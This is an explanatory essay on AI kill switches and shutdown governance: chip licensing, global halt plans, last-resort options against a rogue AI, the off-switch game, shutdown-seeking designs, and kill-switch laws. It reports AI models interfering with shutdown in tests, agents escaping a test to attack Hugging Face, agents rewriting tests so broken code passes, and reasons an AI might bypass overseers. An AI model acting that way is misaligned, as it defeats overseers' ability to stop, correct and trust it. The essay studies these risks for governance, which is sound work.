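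*Technical Requirements* likewise treats computing hardware as the main place to intervene, citing *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues. Only a few dozen advanced factories make the chips, so governments can find and count chips more easily than copies of software.

With an ordinary kill switch, an AI system keeps running if a monitor misses the danger or a manager hesitates, whereas a system with an expiring licence stops unless its overseer renews the licence. If the escalator near Boston had stopped every minute unless an attendant pressed a button, the trapped man would not have needed a passer-by to act. But the escalator would also have stopped whenever the attendant stepped away, even when nobody was in danger.

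Expiry also changes what people have to prove. Suppose one rule lets a regulator stop a system only if it is 90 per cent sure the system is dangerous, while a licensing rule lets it renew a licence only if it is 99 per cent sure the system is safe. A system with a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous would keep running under the first rule and stop under the second. The difference matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic's evidence about biological weapons has been.

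Default-off control can be slow to stop a system. If licences last 30 days and the issuer has no other way to block a chip, a chip can run for up to 30 days after the issuer decides not to renew. Hourly licences would cut the longest delay to an hour, but a three-hour breakdown of the issuing service would then stop every chip. Chips with 30-day licences could keep running through such a breakdown if their owners renewed a few days early.

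CNAS estimated that leading firms could build adequate security in 18 months to four years. It argued that much of the technology was already in use, since Google, for example, remotely checks the chips in its data centres for tampering. *Technical Requirements*, by contrast, gives controls built into chips its lowest readiness rating. CNAS agrees that the existing technology is not secure enough to resist a well-funded attacker who has the chip in a laboratory, and an owner who wants to evade the licence may be such an attacker.

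As a first step, CNAS suggests sending an early version to exported chips as a software update. Manufacturers could then make chips that show visible signs of tampering, which would be enough where inspectors can visit, and later try to make chips that resist tampering. The licence could not control chips without the module, so its effect would be limited until most chips in use had one. It also could not control chips from a country that refused to take part.

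### What default-off control costs

Each renewal is another chance to stop a safe system by mistake. Suppose a regulator wrongly refuses 1 per cent of renewals for safe data centres, and its mistakes are independent of each other. With monthly renewals, a safe data centre has an 11 per cent chance of at least one wrongful stop in a year:

**1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 0.11**

With weekly renewals, the chance is 41 per cent. Shorter licences therefore allow faster stops but cause more needless ones, unless each review is more accurate.

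A regulator could avoid most of these stops by having software renew every licence unless somebody objected, and it might have to if it had millions of chips to review every week. But anyone who suspected a danger would then have to prove it again, and the licence would help mainly if the renewal service failed. Instead, software could check simple conditions at each renewal, such as who owns the chip, while the regulator reviewed the safety of each large training run less often.

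Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes building kill switches into them. In May 2025, members of both parties in the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act. It would require manufacturers to add tracking technology to their chips, and it left open the possibility of remote kill switches later, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. Chinese officials alleged that Nvidia's chips already had backdoors, hidden ways for outsiders to get in.

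Nvidia denied this in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) identifies the writer as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer.

Reber objects mainly that a kill switch gives attackers a single target. Anyone who learned to operate it could disable chips in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic systems. He cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 to encrypt communications while giving the government a way to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Reber argues that the government's access also destroyed users' confidence.

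He also rejects the comparison with a phone that its owner can erase remotely, because the owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it. He compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Nvidia would lose business if foreign customers stopped trusting its chips, but the danger of a single target is real. A thief who stole the key used to sign licences could keep illegal chips running, and an attacker who blocked the renewal service could stop legal ones. CNAS's design addresses only part of Reber's case. Owners would know about the licence, so it would not be a secret backdoor, and it would apply mainly to data-centre chips, not chips in hospital scanners. But a hospital that uses an AI service running in a data centre could still lose that service if the chips there were stopped.

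Eight months before Reber's post, CNAS (2024) pointed out that hardware controls can be designed well or badly. Its example of a good design is the Secure Enclave, a security module in Apple's phones and laptops that accepts only legitimate operating systems and helps deter theft. That module mostly protects the owner against other people, whereas a chip licence would also have to work against the owner. This is harder to engineer and closer to Reber's complaint about the parking brake.

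A licensing system also gives great power to whoever issues the licences. A government could withhold them from a political opponent or a foreign rival and say it was acting for safety. CNAS considers it an advantage that a few allied countries control the supply of advanced chips, because only those countries would have to agree. That control may also give other countries a reason to build their own chips. Requiring two independent bodies to agree before refusing a renewal would make abuse harder but would also slow an emergency stop.

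### An Off Switch for the whole world

Barnett and Scher suggest that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries might operate their Off Switch for dangerous AI work. Its levels could differ in how long a halt lasts and which activities it covers. Barnett and Scher divide a full halt into three stages:

- *Acute risk mitigation* deals with an immediate emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped and is trying to gain power.
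- A *short-term pause* of months or years gives governments time to plan.
- A *long-term moratorium* lasts until researchers are justifiably confident that development can resume without a catastrophe.

Governments could skip the emergency stage by deciding to halt before an emergency happened. Nobody has designed the Off Switch in detail. Barnett and Scher list about 400 research questions for their four scenarios, including which parts of the Off Switch governments would have to build long in advance and whether a version covering only the United States would be a useful start.

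The companion paper *Technical Requirements* considers what a halt would require. Under one plan, Last-minute Wake-up, governments act only after AI has caused substantial harm. They deal with the emergency, then monitor computing worldwide and either shut off chips or allow only jobs they have checked. They also ban some research, because better methods could let people train dangerous models on fewer chips.

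Another plan is a moratorium on making new AI chips. Chip factories are large, costly and fragile, and rival countries could use satellites or electricity readings to verify that a factory had shut down. A moratorium could help prevent an emergency, but it would be little use during one because it would not stop chips already in use. *Technical Requirements* cites forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so a late moratorium would leave far more chips running.

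Every plan the paper compares needs substantial control over computing power, and most rely on at least some technology that is far from ready. Several would also intrude on ordinary life. The paper lists tracking leading researchers and monitoring their work among the possible measures, and acknowledges that such measures would greatly expand government authority.

Barnett and Scher argue that a treaty with the same rules for every country would be less likely to lead to authoritarian control than one country racing ahead and imposing a halt on everyone else. That comparison is reasonable, but the danger of abuse would remain. They ask how to prevent someone from seizing the Off Switch illegitimately, and how to stop a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with people's, from using it to shut down other AI systems.

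*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes three layers of control. Companies would be able to stop their own systems quickly. Governments would be able to stop several companies at once. Finally, a world leader with evidence that a system was catastrophically dangerous could alert other leaders, and all of them would shut down systems trained with nearly as much computing power.

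This international trigger would be fast because nobody would have to examine each system. It would also cause false alarms, because systems trained with the same amount of computing power can behave very differently. If the danger came from a mistake in one company's training methods, the shutdown order would stop many systems without that mistake and miss a smaller one that had it.

ControlAI also wants regular drills, for example a full shutdown of all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. The services would be down for ten minutes a year, or about 0.002 per cent of the time. ControlAI compares the drills with tests of the hotline between Washington and Moscow, in which operators send a message every hour. A drill would show whether a shutdown order reaches every company and whether customers can cope briefly without the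 service.

The drill would not test whether anyone can recognise a danger in time, because companies would know the date in advance and could prepare. A drill limited to services would also leave out training runs and internal tests. The agents in OpenAI's July attack came from internal tests of models that customers could not use.

Officials can practise the decision separately. RAND's *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior members of the US National Security Council. They had to diagnose a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and recommend a response to the president. An exercise like this costs little and disrupts nobody, and it could be combined with a technical drill to time the whole process from first report to shutdown.

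### Last-resort options

If an AI system had spread around the world, no company could stop it by switching off its own machines. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three options the United States might use quickly and alone in that situation, and finds none of them reliable. He assumes that the system threatens humanity or the survival of the government, since nothing less could justify the damage these options would cause.

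One proposed mechanism is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude. This produces an *electromagnetic pulse*, a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field to about a tenth of its strength, and large computing facilities may be similarly shielded. Vermeer thinks nobody could know the real effect without setting off a pulse.

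Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take about 150. The atmosphere would need time to recover between explosions, and how much time is unknown. The pulses could wreck the electricity supply that people would need to survive and fight back, while backups in shielded places might survive. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate, which is the kind of error Schelling feared.

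Another option is to shut down the internet. Vermeer considers three ways of doing it:

- *Withdrawing routes.* Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of them are outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
- *Disabling the address book.* The domain name system translates names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the information, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI that already knew the numerical addresses could continue to use them.
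- *Cutting physical connections.* More than 1,500 exchange points and 600 active or planned undersea cables link the world's networks. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. Private cables, satellites and connections within each country would remain.

Any of these could slow the AI system's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but copies already running would keep running. Payments, emergency services and industrial controls could also fail, and the people trying to organise a response would lose much of their own communication.

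The remaining option is to release a specialised AI to hunt down the rogue one. If this worked, it would do less damage than a nuclear explosion, but the idea is speculative, and people might lose control of the second AI too.

Vermeer concludes that governments should prepare together before a crisis and put most of their effort into preventing one. His study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so it doesn't show that every response to a rogue AI would fail. The important deadline is when the system spreads beyond places where local measures work. After that, a government has only slow, damaging and uncertain options.

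### When would an AI let someone switch it off?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell observed that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An AI will fail at almost any goal if someone switches it off first, so it may have a reason to stop them. Some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to design an AI that has no reason to resist.

The *off-switch game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a mathematical model of this problem. An AI can act at once, switch itself off or wait and let a person decide. The AI wants what the person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 40 per cent chance of costing her 10. Switching itself off is worth nothing. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average:

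**0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2**

If the AI waits, the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. The AI does best by leaving the switch alone because the human knows something it doesn't. If the AI were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by asking. It would also gain nothing if the human chose wrongly 40 per cent of the time, because waiting would then be worth only 2 points.

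That result assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an AI writes code to delete some files. The person knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code is of an older or a newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

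| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, while a person with version 2.0 should agree, because running it would be worth +2 on average. The two versions are equally likely, so always asking is worth 1 point on average.

The pair can do better if the AI runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. Running the older code is worth 1 point on average. When the AI asks about newer code, a person with version 1.0 refuses and one with version 2.0 agrees, for an average of 2.5 points. The whole plan averages 1.75 points. The AI therefore bypasses the person half the time, even though it shares her goals and she makes no mistakes.

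Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer to a person without losing anything if it knows nothing useful beyond what she knows, and that it never needs to defer if she knows nothing useful beyond what it knows. When each knows something useful that the other doesn't, the AI might defer only when her knowledge could change the decision. This is a problem for kill switches because people may most need one for a system that has access to more information than they do.

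If the AI could tell the person everything it had observed, she could make every decision herself. In the file example, she would run the code only in the two good cases, for an average of 2 points, and the AI could safely wait every time. That is a good argument for AI systems that report fully on what they are doing. But a powerful system may take in far more than a person can read. Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can sometimes make the AI defer less, and so can giving the person more information. A designer who wants the AI always to wait may have to accept worse results, such as 1 point instead of 1.75 in the file example.

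The game also assumes that the AI shares the person's goals and that asking her has no downside. An AI with different goals could have much stronger reasons to avoid being switched off.

### An AI that seeks its own shutdown

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes reversing Russell's problem by making shutdown the AI's main goal. Martin and colleagues and, later, Goldstein and Robinson had already explored this idea. The AI would also have a secondary goal, such as helping its users, which it would pursue only if it could not shut itself down. The mechanism is supposed to shut the AI down when it becomes too capable, much as a boiler's safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

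Conitzer imagines two *sandboxes*, or restricted computing environments, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one and talks to people through a limited channel, such as text messages. A simple button between the two walls shuts the AI down. The developer makes the outer wall as strong as possible but deliberately makes the inner one weak, so that an AI with any dangerous ability can use it to get through.

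For example, the developer could tell the AI about a public website that triggers shutdown if the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted internet access could then visit the site at once. To guard against an AI that could manipulate people, the developer could give it puzzles about human psychology that are easier than manipulating a real person. Solving the puzzles would open the inner wall.

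Detection and decision could take almost no time, because nobody has to notice the danger or give an order. This AI would be trying to set off the alarm, whereas ordinary monitors have to catch an AI that may be trying to hide. Users would lose the service without warning, but the developer could keep an older model ready for them.

Conitzer does not claim that the proposal is sure to work. He sets out four conditions under which nobody would ever build a dangerous AI:

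1. The inner wall opens to an AI somewhat weaker than any dangerous one.
2. The developer tries out an AI in the range between opening the wall and being dangerous before it builds a stronger one.
3. That AI leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button immediately.
4. People then stop building stronger AI.

Conitzer describes an AI by a list of abilities, but a single score can illustrate the argument. Suppose an AI needs a score of 50 to open the inner wall and becomes dangerous at 80. If successive models score 45, 60 and 75, the model that scores 60 shuts itself down and development ends. If the scores jump from 45 to 85, the first model able to press the button is already dangerous. It might still press the button, but it could do harm in the process.

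Each condition could fail. Designers may overlook a dangerous ability and provide no way for an AI that has it to shut down. Training may give the AI a different goal from the one the designers intended. An AI that has also learned to complete every task it receives might delay shutdown until it finishes its secondary task, perhaps making large changes in the world along the way. An AI might also look for a destructive way to ensure that it stays off, or build other AI systems to help.

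The AI might also waste time trying to escape when it should be working. Conitzer thinks a developer could set things up so that it soon gives up and does its job, but a company might still leave out the valve to avoid even that small loss.

The fourth condition depends entirely on people. A developer whose AI has shut itself down has lost a product and may be tempted to strengthen the inner wall and try again, much as hospital staff silence an alarm after each false warning. If the developer does this after every shutdown, each new AI will have to be more capable than the last to reach the button, and eventually one may be dangerous before it gets there.

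Conitzer also describes an AI that works well for years without finding a way out. People come to rely on it completely, and then one day it finds a way out and stops working. They could go back to an older model, if they could manage without the newer one in the meantime. But if the AI escaped by using a newly published discovery, the older model might be able to use it too.

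## Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

A developer can shut down its own model whenever it likes, but a government needs legal authority to force a shutdown. The law that grants this authority usually sets a trigger, a condition that must be met before the government can act. Legislators write the trigger before anyone knows what the emergency will look like, and officials must later decide whether events have met it.

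Few laws contain such a condition. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding requirement to stop, or to be able to stop, in only seven. The table compares provisions from three of these with two American bills:

| Measure | Who decides to stop | What has to happen first | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | The developer | Conditions that the developer sets in advance | Vetoed, September 2024 |
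| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | That person's own judgement | Adopted 2024 |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | The European Commission | The Commission finds a measure necessary and appropriate | Usable since August 2026 |
| Korea's informatization law | Any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | In force |
| Vietnam's AI law | The developer, the provider or a state agency | A serious incident | In force since March 2026 |
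| US AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Introduced July 2026, not passed |

### Laws that leave the decision to the company

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every modified version they controlled. Developers would also have had to describe in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a shutdown, taking into account the risk that it could disrupt critical infrastructure.

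State officials would not have gained the power to order a shutdown. The written conditions might still have been useful, because an engineer on call could have pointed to them and outsiders could have noticed if the developer ignored them. But the developer would have chosen the conditions, and it had a commercial reason to make them hard to meet.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, require the developer to supply a "stop" button or something similar to halt the system "in a safe state", which the Act does not define. The organisation using the system assigns someone to oversee it. That person may press the button, but no public authority can order anyone to do so.

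Article 26 adds a duty to stop using a system. For example, a hospital that uses a high-risk system to rank emergency patients must suspend it if the hospital has "reason to consider" that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions. Perez calls this kind of trigger self-judging, because the organisation under the duty also decides whether the duty applies. The hospital is badly placed to judge, since it cannot inspect the model and the developer wrote the instructions. If it does suspend the system, it must notify the developer and the national authority, but other hospitals can keep using theirs.

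The national authority can order a developer to withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and can require changes to one that complies but is still dangerous. It may give the developer of a non-compliant system up to fifteen working days to act. Fifteen working days is reasonable for fixing a biased recruitment program, but far too long when an agent is breaking into computers.

### Powers that don't depend on a death toll

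Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, even if the model has caused no deaths. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). In September it was not known whether the Commission had used it, because the EU's AI Office had published nothing about it. The power applies to what a company offers on the European market. OpenAI says the model behind most of the July attack was internal and never on the market, so there would have been nothing to recall.

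South Korea's law most clearly allows officials to order a shutdown before harm occurs. The head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. However, Perez doubts that the power would work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the central government and no particular agency is responsible for being ready to use it.

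Vietnam's law lets state agencies require a system's suspension after a serious incident. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, agencies can also do so on a finding that the system risks causing serious harm. China's 2026 rules for humanlike chatbots require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service. Regulators can order the service stopped if the provider refuses to correct violations.

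### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would be the first American law to give officials explicit power over an AI system in operation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill in the US House on 23 July 2026.

The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. The company must also offer such a system to others, for example as a hosted service, and have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year. A start-up with an equally powerful model but few customers would fall outside the bill, though the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could change them to include it.

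Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to make a rule requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The department must also consider requiring a graded response, but could decide against it. A company might slow the system, give it less computing power, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version. These steps would apply when there was "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident, so a company could start on fairly weak evidence.

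Before issuing an emergency order, the Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. Officials then verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or another method. Perez notes that the EU law never requires anyone to take this last step in the chain from the first sign of trouble to a verified stop.

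The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary has five days to answer, and a request that gets no answer is treated as refused. A company could therefore wait a week with its product switched off and receive no reasons. It can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, and it does not say when an order expires or what the company must prove before restarting.

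Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. A $20 million fine is about 15 days' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its models, but three and a half hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company might prefer to pay, in which case the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the order.

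One exception could weaken the duty. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose switch failed during an emergency, as long as it repaired the switch within that time.

### An incident that "has occurred"

The Secretary can give an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill lists four kinds, all outside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (*red-teaming* means attacking a system to find its weaknesses):

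1. Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. There is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

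If officials order a shutdown only after deaths or damage, the order will come too late for the first victims. For example, if an agent's damage starts at $100,000 and doubles every hour, it passes $100 million after ten hours. If officials need five more hours to consult each other and give the order, the damage reaches about $3.3 billion before the order reaches the company. A danger that kills slowly, such as a pathogen that a model helped design, could kill ten people long after the model had finished its part.

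The loss-of-control definition, by contrast, is too broad. Its examples include a system that gets hold of its own weights or subverts a monitor, but it isn't limited to them. If a customer asks a coding agent to fix a program and the agent rewrites the test so that the broken program passes, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Perez cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that every frontier model it tested tried to cheat. If the models do the same in ordinary use, the Secretary could find a covered incident for almost any of them on almost any day.

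The proportionality requirement should prevent a nationwide shutdown over one faked test. But the bill doesn't set a standard of proof, and a company that thought an order excessive would have to obey it before challenging it.

Officials who wanted to prevent a disaster would probably rely on the loss-of-control definition. If they thought there was a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe next week, the break-even rule might easily justify a shutdown, but the bill doesn't accept a probability as grounds for an order. They could act in time under the bill only if the model had recently done something less serious that met the definition. Otherwise they would have to wait or use another law.

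A shutdown that can be ordered only after an incident can still prevent later ones. In 2019, after two fatal crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence. An AI model may likewise be running in thousands of places when it causes harm in one, and a shutdown order could prevent harm in the others. This is a good reason to have the power, but it assumes that people can still respond after the first incident.

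Congress could write a Korean-style trigger of imminent harm into the bill. Officials could then lawfully act early, but there would be more room for mistakes and abuse. The standard could be lower for mild measures, such as suspending one account for a day, and higher for stopping a service that millions of people use. The bill already includes the ideas of credible risk and proportionality, but it applies credible risk only to the measures that companies may have to build, not to the Secretary's order.

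### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a hacking test, so the bill's exclusion for structured testing could have applied to the best-known AI incident of 2026. The draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain why the wording fits the attack poorly.

The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment". OpenAI lost control of that environment when the agents reached the internet, and Hugging Face's computers were never part of the test. On this reading, the attack was not part of red-teaming, so the Secretary could have acted. But the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled. A lawyer for the developer could argue that everything the agents did was part of a structured test that went wrong.

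There would also have been a dispute about whether the bill applied to the model that led the attack. The bill covers companies that make their technology available to others, which OpenAI does with many models but not with that one. The text is unclear on whether a company's duties extend to models it keeps to itself.

The misbehaviour that began in May is easier to classify because it started in a training run, which is not obviously testing. If the forbidden internet access that staff noticed around 26 May counted as a covered incident, OpenAI would have had to report it within 15 days, by about 10 June, a month before the breach. But the company would first have had to recognise the access as a loss of control, and its staff did not.

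If only the attack itself counted, the law would have done little good. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents around 20 July, so its report would have been due on 4 August, six days after it shut down the last version of the model. Officials could have acted sooner, after Hugging Face's announcement, but they would not have known whom to order to stop.

The European definition of a serious incident doesn't fit much better. It lists four kinds of harm, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds only one plausible for this attack, namely serious harm to property or the environment.

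Congress could solve most of this by excluding a test only while its effects stay within the test environment. Developers could then provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without creating a legal emergency, but the exclusion would end if an agent reached somebody else's computer.

### What governments can do without a dedicated law

The US government has already stopped a model without the bill, through its June order against Anthropic. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the order revealed enormous government power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when, or by what standard, to use it. Perez cites a report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

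The AI Kill Switch Act would have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June, including a proportionality test and a deadline for an answer. It might have ruled out the order, because researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and a weakness found in testing is not a covered incident under the bill. But the bill leaves the government's export-control powers in place, so an official who could not meet its conditions might use those instead.

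The government can also ask a company to delay a release, as it did with GPT-5.6. OpenAI complied under protest, although no law required it to. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for sharing models with the government before release, and expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. The accord that six AI companies signed with the president in September recommends audits and internal controls but has no provision for halting a system.

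In California, Newsom is reconsidering the idea he vetoed. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026) reports that on 18 September he ordered a panel of experts to draft a guide to AI safety and consider a kill switch for advanced systems, citing the federal government's failure to create meaningful oversight. The panel will study ways to implement a switch, but the order does not require companies to install one or officials to use it. The same article describes the federal bill as stalled. In early October the bill was still in subcommittee, with Moran as its only cosponsor. The Arizona Daily Star's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* reports that members of both parties have introduced kill-switch bills, but some Senate Republicans remain opposed.

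The UK also has export controls that could cover AI. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that they are primarily meant to keep risky technology from leaving the country, so they are poorly suited to a domestic emergency. An MP has proposed an amendment to forthcoming legislation to address the danger of a superintelligent AI escaping human control. The government does not seem to want such a power; Hale (2026) reported on 14 September, in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, that it had rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

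Even with its own shutdown power, Britain would face another difficulty, because American companies run most of the models its people use. A British order could block access in Britain, but the weights and data centres would often be abroad. The reverse happened with the June order, when a foreign government cut off British users without warning.

### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Perez's study is the best evidence on whether people fail to stop AI systems because they lack the legal power to do so. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of 1,480 reported harms and near misses going back to 2003. He developed his coding rules on 80 incidents, applied them to the other 1,400, and then dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm.

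Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, did the coding separately. They recorded what stopped the system or, if nothing did, what could have stopped it. An action counted as a stop only if it interrupted the harm. In 2016, for example, a shopping centre withdrew its security robots days after one had knocked into a small child. This did not count because the harm was already complete.

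| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Something stopped the system | 241 | 20% |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| The technology existed, but nobody had the legal authority | 506 | 42% |
| The technology was missing | 126 | 10% |

Missing authority was therefore the largest category, though it accounts for only about half of the 972 cases in which the system kept going. In more than a third of the 972, somebody could have used an existing control or legal power but did not. New legislation would not have helped in those cases unless it also made somebody responsible for acting.

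Institutions carried out most of the stops. Companies withdrew 76 systems, government bodies stopped 58, courts 41, and infrastructure providers cut off 34. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to a kill switch in the ordinary sense, worked in only 32 cases.

The split between legal and technical gaps depends on how one classifies deepfakes and similar material. Perez treats them as legal gaps because the law mainly lacked a duty to remove them and a remedy that works across borders. He acknowledges that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, so a reader might call the gap technical. Informational harms make up 236 of the 506 legal gaps. If all 236 were counted as technical instead, technical gaps would outnumber legal ones by 362 to 270.

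The two models also agreed in only about 60 per cent of incidents on what could have stopped the system. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.32. Perez resolved the disagreements by a procedure he had fixed beforehand. He also re-examined 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the answer in five. These weaknesses matter less for the finding that people seldom stopped the systems, because agreement on that question was higher and the margin is large.

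The pattern reverses for autonomous systems. In 35 incidents with an agentic system, a stop was possible but absent, and in 30 of them the technology was missing. Perez counted self-driving cars and robots as agentic, and they account for 23 of the 30. Only six involved software agents, the kind that broke into Hugging Face. Six cases are too few to show what future legislation should concentrate on, although the overall count seems to support the part of the AI Kill Switch Act that makes companies build controls more than the part that lets officials give orders.

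He found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer. In the other, a chatbot kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. Neither looks much like the emergencies that kill-switch bills are meant for, so we can learn little from past harm about how officials would handle one.

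### Arguments over the government's power

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyberattack. The time budget supports this view, because officials would have to learn of the incident, investigate it and consult two other departments, while an agent can do serious damage in minutes. An order is more useful against a danger that lasts for days or that a company refuses to deal with.

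The sponsors can answer that the bill also requires companies to keep their own controls, which are much faster. A supporter quoted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office points out that no law guarantees that developers can shut down a system that has slipped out of control. Perez reviewed the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found no promise to build in this capability and nothing about halting a model that is already running. OpenAI has shown since July that it can stop its models, but it developed the means voluntarily and could neglect them.

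Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to exceed it. This could happen if the department made a checklist and never tested the switches. The danger would be smaller if the department required realistic drills, which the bill neither requires nor forbids.

He worries more about abuse. He calls a government kill switch over an information technology extraordinarily dangerous, raises First Amendment free-speech concerns and recalls an "internet kill switch" that legislators proposed in 2010 and dropped, partly for this reason. An administration that disliked a chatbot's answers could claim to have found an unintended goal in it. The bill requires a report to Congress after each order and allows a court to review it, but the court may rule only after the order has had its political effect. Lieu defends the bill by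 saying that the government should have "clear authority and process", and the process it sets out is better than an unpublished export-control letter.

An expiry date would reduce the danger. Perez proposes that an emergency order should identify the activity to be stopped, give reasons and lapse after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. It should also state the conditions for restarting. An official who wanted to keep a harmless service off would have to keep defending the decision, and one who had made an honest mistake could let the order lapse without admitting it.

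Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, argue that it remains dangerously unclear who would use the power to shut down AI, what they would shut off, and when doing so would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act specifies who would hold the power, and its list of measures partly specifies what they could shut off. But its definition of loss of control still leaves it largely unclear when a shutdown would be justified.

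A shutdown could also do harm. The bill directs the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on companies' controls, but has no such requirement for an emergency order, which only has to be proportionate to the incident. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) makes the most extreme version of this argument. A small change to the bill, requiring the Secretary to also weigh the harm from a shutdown, could address more moderate concerns.

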